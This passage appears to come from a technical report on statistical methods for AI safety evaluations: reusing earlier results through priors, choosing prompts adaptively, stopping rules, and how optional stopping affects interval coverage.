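where m is the prior probability that the new version differs from the old one. The new data then change the weights, because Bayes' theorem multiplies each by the probability that its component gave to those data. If m is one-half and 10 of 200 new outputs are unsafe, the weight on the old posterior falls from 50% to 1.4%.

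The table gives the estimated unsafe rate after 200 new outputs, calculated for the same 2,000 old ones.

| Use of old results | 2 unsafe (1%) | 4 unsafe (2%) | 10 unsafe (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Full weight | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Power prior, a = 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Power prior, a set by agreement | 1.1% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| Mixture, m = 0.5 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

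The last two methods respond well to a fivefold increase but largely miss a doubling, because four unsafe outputs are too few to cast doubt on the old results.

Bennett and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated medical trials. Each trial had a planned control group of 200 patients and could borrow results from 100 earlier patients. A false positive means declaring a treatment better when it is not.

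| Method | Control patients saved if old and new agree | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No old data | 0 | 2.5% |
| Power prior, a set by agreement | about 60 | 5.6% |
| Power prior, a = probability that the rates are within 8 points | about 70 | about 8% |
| Mixture, 90% weight on old data | 80 | about 16% |

No old data could be used if the false-positive rate had to stay at 2.5% for every possible control rate. In a safety evaluation, the corresponding error is approving an update that made the model worse, and a developer who borrows old results accepts a higher risk of that error.

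### Results from related models

Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models answering 30 questions, then gave each model a small random update. They used between 1 and 16 old runs of every question as the prior for the updated models. With few new runs, using the old ones brought the estimated ranking closer to the true ranking. But a prior of 16 old runs gave a less accurate ranking than a uniform prior as new runs accumulated.

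The simulated updates were all modest, so the study doesn't show what happens after a large change in behaviour. It may also understate the benefit of old results, because each simulated update redrew the difficulty of every question, whereas a real update probably leaves many hard questions hard.

Old results can also guide the choice of questions without counting as evidence about the new model. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier models' results to predict the new model's success on each question. Their method then favours questions with uncertain outcomes. Each answer contributes

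average prediction + (result − prediction) / (N·q),

where N is the number of questions and q is the probability of choosing this one. The second term corrects for bad predictions on average. In the best cases, the method needed a fifth as many questions as uniform sampling for an interval of the same length.

Rare failures could make this estimate unstable. The method seldom picks a prompt that earlier models always handled safely, and by default q can be as low as one-twentieth of its uniform value. If the new model fails on such a prompt, that failure can count as much as 20 ordinary ones. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also warns that old results may help less when a new model differs greatly from earlier ones.

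### Stopping when the interval is short enough

Instead of fixing the sample size in advance, an evaluator can grade outputs in batches and stop once the interval is within the limit. For the net score, this happens when n reaches about

4z²V/ℓ² − α0,

where V is the variance of one coded output. For a length of 0.10, Model A needs about 180 outputs, while a model whose outputs are half safe and half unsafe needs about 1,530.

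V averages one-half over the (1, 1, 1) prior, so this rule takes about 765 outputs on average. That is slightly more than the 723 that the average-length criterion requires, but every interval meets the limit. A fixed sample guarantees this only at the worst-case size of about 1,530, twice the stopping rule's average.

It is less clear whether the final interval still has 95% coverage. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) calls it a "fundamental flaw" to assume that an ordinary interval keeps its confidence level under such a rule. However, Nordin and Schultzberg prove in *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) that coverage approaches the intended level as the length limit shrinks towards zero. Their rule depends on the estimated variance and not directly on the estimated effect, so it does not favour large effects.

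When unsafe outputs are rare, a lower estimated rate comes with a lower estimated variance, so a sample that happens to contain few unsafe outputs gives a short interval. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% and the evaluator stops when the 95% HPD interval is no longer than 4 percentage points. This usually takes around 450 outputs. But there is a 2.5% chance that none of the first 72 outputs is unsafe, and the evaluator then stops with an interval from 0 to 4%, which excludes the true rate. These cases alone account for half of the 5% of intervals that should miss the true rate. Requiring at least 200 outputs before stopping makes such early misses much less likely.

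### Choosing which prompt to run next

Kher and colleagues save runs by choosing prompts adaptively. They estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold, where passing might mean refusing a harmful request. Using the beta posteriors described earlier, the method works as follows:

1. For each prompt, calculate γ, the probability that its pass rate is below the threshold. The variance of the estimated count is the sum of γ(1 − γ).
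2. Calculate how much one more run of each prompt would be expected to reduce this variance.
3. Run the prompt with the largest expected reduction, grade the output, update its posterior and repeat.

They compared this "greedy" method with running the prompts in turn, using 1,000 simulated evaluations for most results. The table shows how many runs each method needed to reach the same accuracy. These numbers were calculated from the percentages in their appendix.

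| Benchmark | Prompts | Threshold | Runs in turn | Greedy runs | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 27 | 0.9 | 405 | 243 | 40% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 15 | 0.9 | 225 | 120 | 47% |
| MT-Bench (comparing two models) | 80 | 0.75 | 4,000 | 2,080 | 48% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 100 | 0.95 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |

The method saved no runs on JailbreakBench, the only safety benchmark. GPT-4o-mini refused nearly every prompt almost every time, so there was little reason to prefer one prompt over another. Confirming a refusal rate above 95% also takes many runs. Under a flat prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to reach a 95% probability that the rate is that high. With thresholds of 0.8 or lower, however, the method saved 54 to 84% of the runs.

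The savings also depend on how one measures accuracy. Kher and colleagues compared each estimate with the posterior from all their stored outputs. On GAIA, after an average of ten runs per question, running the questions in turn gave 3.4 times the error of the greedy method. The ratio was only 1.1 when they instead compared the estimates with a simple count of questions whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold. They attribute the smaller gap to noise in that count, which used 20 runs per question.

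### Does early stopping invalidate a Bayesian interval?

Kher and colleagues write that the posterior remains valid when earlier results determine which prompt to run next. By the same reasoning, a decision to stop early that depends only on the grades already seen adds no information about the model, so the posterior is the same as if the sample size had been fixed in advance.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, agree only in part. They repeated simulations by Jeffrey Rouder, which drew true effects from the prior and stopped once the odds between two hypotheses reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. The stated odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. When they instead set the true effect to one plausible value, the odds were slightly wrong with a fixed sample size and much further off with early stopping. They conclude that early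 stopping is a problem for analysts who use default priors that don't represent their real beliefs.

Their experiments concern odds rather than interval lengths, but the example of 72 outputs shows the same disagreement. If unsafe rates across models followed the flat (1, 1, 1) prior, 95% of models with 72 clean outputs would have a rate below 4%. But if a model's true rate is 5%, every evaluation that stops after 72 clean outputs gives an interval that excludes the true rate. The flat prior is plainly a default, since few people expect a third of a safety-trained model's outputs to be unsafe.

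A wrong model of the data can do even more damage. In another experiment, Kher and colleagues estimated how often a language-model judge would give each response the top score. One judge often scored the same response very high one time and very low another, a pattern their second statistical model could not represent. Adaptive sampling concentrated on those responses, and that model's 90% intervals contained the true value in only 13 to 23% of runs. The Dirichlet-multinomial model's intervals contained it in 98 to 100% of runs.

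Stopping when the result looks good is riskier than stopping when the interval is short. Suppose a model's unsafe rate is exactly at the permitted limit, and its developer checks a 95% interval at ten equally spaced points. By the normal approximation, the chance that at least one interval lies entirely below the limit is about 10%, compared with 2.5% for a single check. With unlimited checks, such an interval is certain to appear eventually.

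A regulator should therefore want coverage that holds at every true rate, especially near the limit, because developers have an incentive to stop when the results look favourable. Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei (2017), in *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials*, call this property "particularly desirable in practice". Their stopping rule guarantees coverage only on average over the prior, because they could not derive the best rule for the stricter guarantee.

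The simplest way to protect coverage is to fix the sample size in advance. A confidence sequence instead lets the evaluator check the results continuously and stop at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes sequences of intervals that have at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true value. One construction tests each possible value with a series of bets that would be fair or unfavourable if that value were true, and rejects the value if the bettor's money grows twentyfold. At any given sample size, the resulting interval is longer than one designed for a fixed sample size.

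A developer comparing internal versions may reasonably accept coverage averaged over a prior if the prior reflects the range of unsafe rates in the developer's earlier models. The developer should still record the stopping rule so that others can judge the result by a stricter standard.

These guarantees don't correct a judge's errors. If an evaluator stops when the interval from the judge's labels alone is short enough, that interval may be around a biased value, so the stopping rule should use the length of the corrected interval. If the precision limit keeps the corrected interval longer than the target, the evaluator needs more human labels before continuing.
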